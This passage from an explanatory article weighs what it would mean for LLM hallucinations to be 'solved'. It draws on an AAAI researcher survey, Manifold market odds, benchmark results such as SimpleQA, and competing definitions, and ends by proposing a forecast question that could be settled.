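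On the original leaderboard, GPT-5's hallucination rate in August 2025 was 1.4%, already below the 4.5% that Nielsen's line gives for that date. His forecast could therefore be right for short summaries but badly wrong for other uses.

### What researchers and traders expected

Researchers were less optimistic than executives. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers for a report published in March 2025, and 475 responded, according to AIhub. Around 60% disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved (AAAI, 2025). Of six research directions for improving factuality, respondents most often considered new neural-network architectures important (73%), followed by external fact-checking tools (70%).

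The survey didn't define "soon", and 59% of respondents agreed that trustworthiness itself is ill-defined, so the 60% can't be checked against a date. The report called factuality "far from solved", noting that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's questions correctly. By February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly. (The same chapter credits SimpleQA to Google, although OpenAI made it, so experts writing about factuality make factual errors too.)

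Traders on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, have become less confident that hallucinations will be fixed by the end of 2028. Their estimate on *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* fell from 58% in November 2024 to 49% in April 2025, 45% in December 2025 and 40% in February 2026. They thought an earlier fix was unlikely, giving *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* a 5% chance in June 2025 and 8% that November.

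The traders behind this decline were betting both on the models and on how the question's creator would decide. He said that a reputable report of a 95% reduction in hallucinations could be enough for Yes, but that he would probably answer No if he could copy someone's prompt and get a hallucination himself. Both conditions could easily be met at once, because a system that errs once in a thousand answers would still produce errors that he could reproduce by copying a prompt.

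Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, asked whether leading systems would still "regularly" hallucinate. Under his narrower definition, citing a nonexistent book counts as a hallucination but an ordinary mistake doesn't. In April 2025, Manifold's *[Carlini questions] SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems* showed a 61% probability for January 2027 and 42% for January 2030, with only six traders. "Regularly" means often enough that "it matters", which again leaves the decision to the judge.

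### What "solved" would have to mean

The same systems pass or fail depending on the rule:

| Meaning of "solved" | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Wrong less than 20% of the time | GPT-5 with search passes on SimpleQA (at most 5% wrong); Claude Opus 4.5 with search fails on HalluHard (about 30% of claims) |
| Under 3% wrong, with over half of questions attempted | Gemini 4 Carbon comes close from memory on AA-Omniscience (about 5% wrong, 64% attempted) |
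| Nobody can find a prompt that produces a hallucination | No useful chatbot passes |
| The system makes no false statements | A program that declines every question passes |

A Manifold trader proposed the second rule for SimpleQA. Its form is sensible because it limits both wrong answers and refusals. But about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so a perfect system might fail. The last row is close to AAAI's definition of a factual system as one that refrains from false statements. Altman called that approach "naive" in 2023. He said developers could make models speak only when completely sure, but the result wouldn't have "the magic that people like so much", according to ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*.

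Faulty reference answers in SimpleQA are a problem even for predictions stated as a reduction relative to GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4 had answered 60% of the questions wrongly. If graders marked a perfect system wrong on the 3% with faulty reference answers, it would show a reduction of only 95%, so the test couldn't confirm the 99% that some traders wanted. SimpleQA also exaggerates later progress because, as one trader on Manifold points out, its questions were chosen from those that GPT-4 tended to get wrong.

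Manifold's *AI honesty #1* also shows why forecasters have to specify whether the best system or the most widely used one counts. One system might avoid hallucinations by keeping to documents it has retrieved, while other popular chatbots continue to make things up.

A question that people could settle would therefore specify the product and its settings, whether it can search, who writes the prompts, what counts as a hallucination, who checks the answers, the maximum share of wrong answers, and the minimum share of right ones. For example, on 31 December 2028, will the default version of the most widely used chatbot, with search, answer at least 90% of 2,000 newly sampled factual questions from real users correctly and no more than 1% wrongly? Two people would check each answer against sources. With 2,000 questions, a measured rate of 1% would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage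 points.
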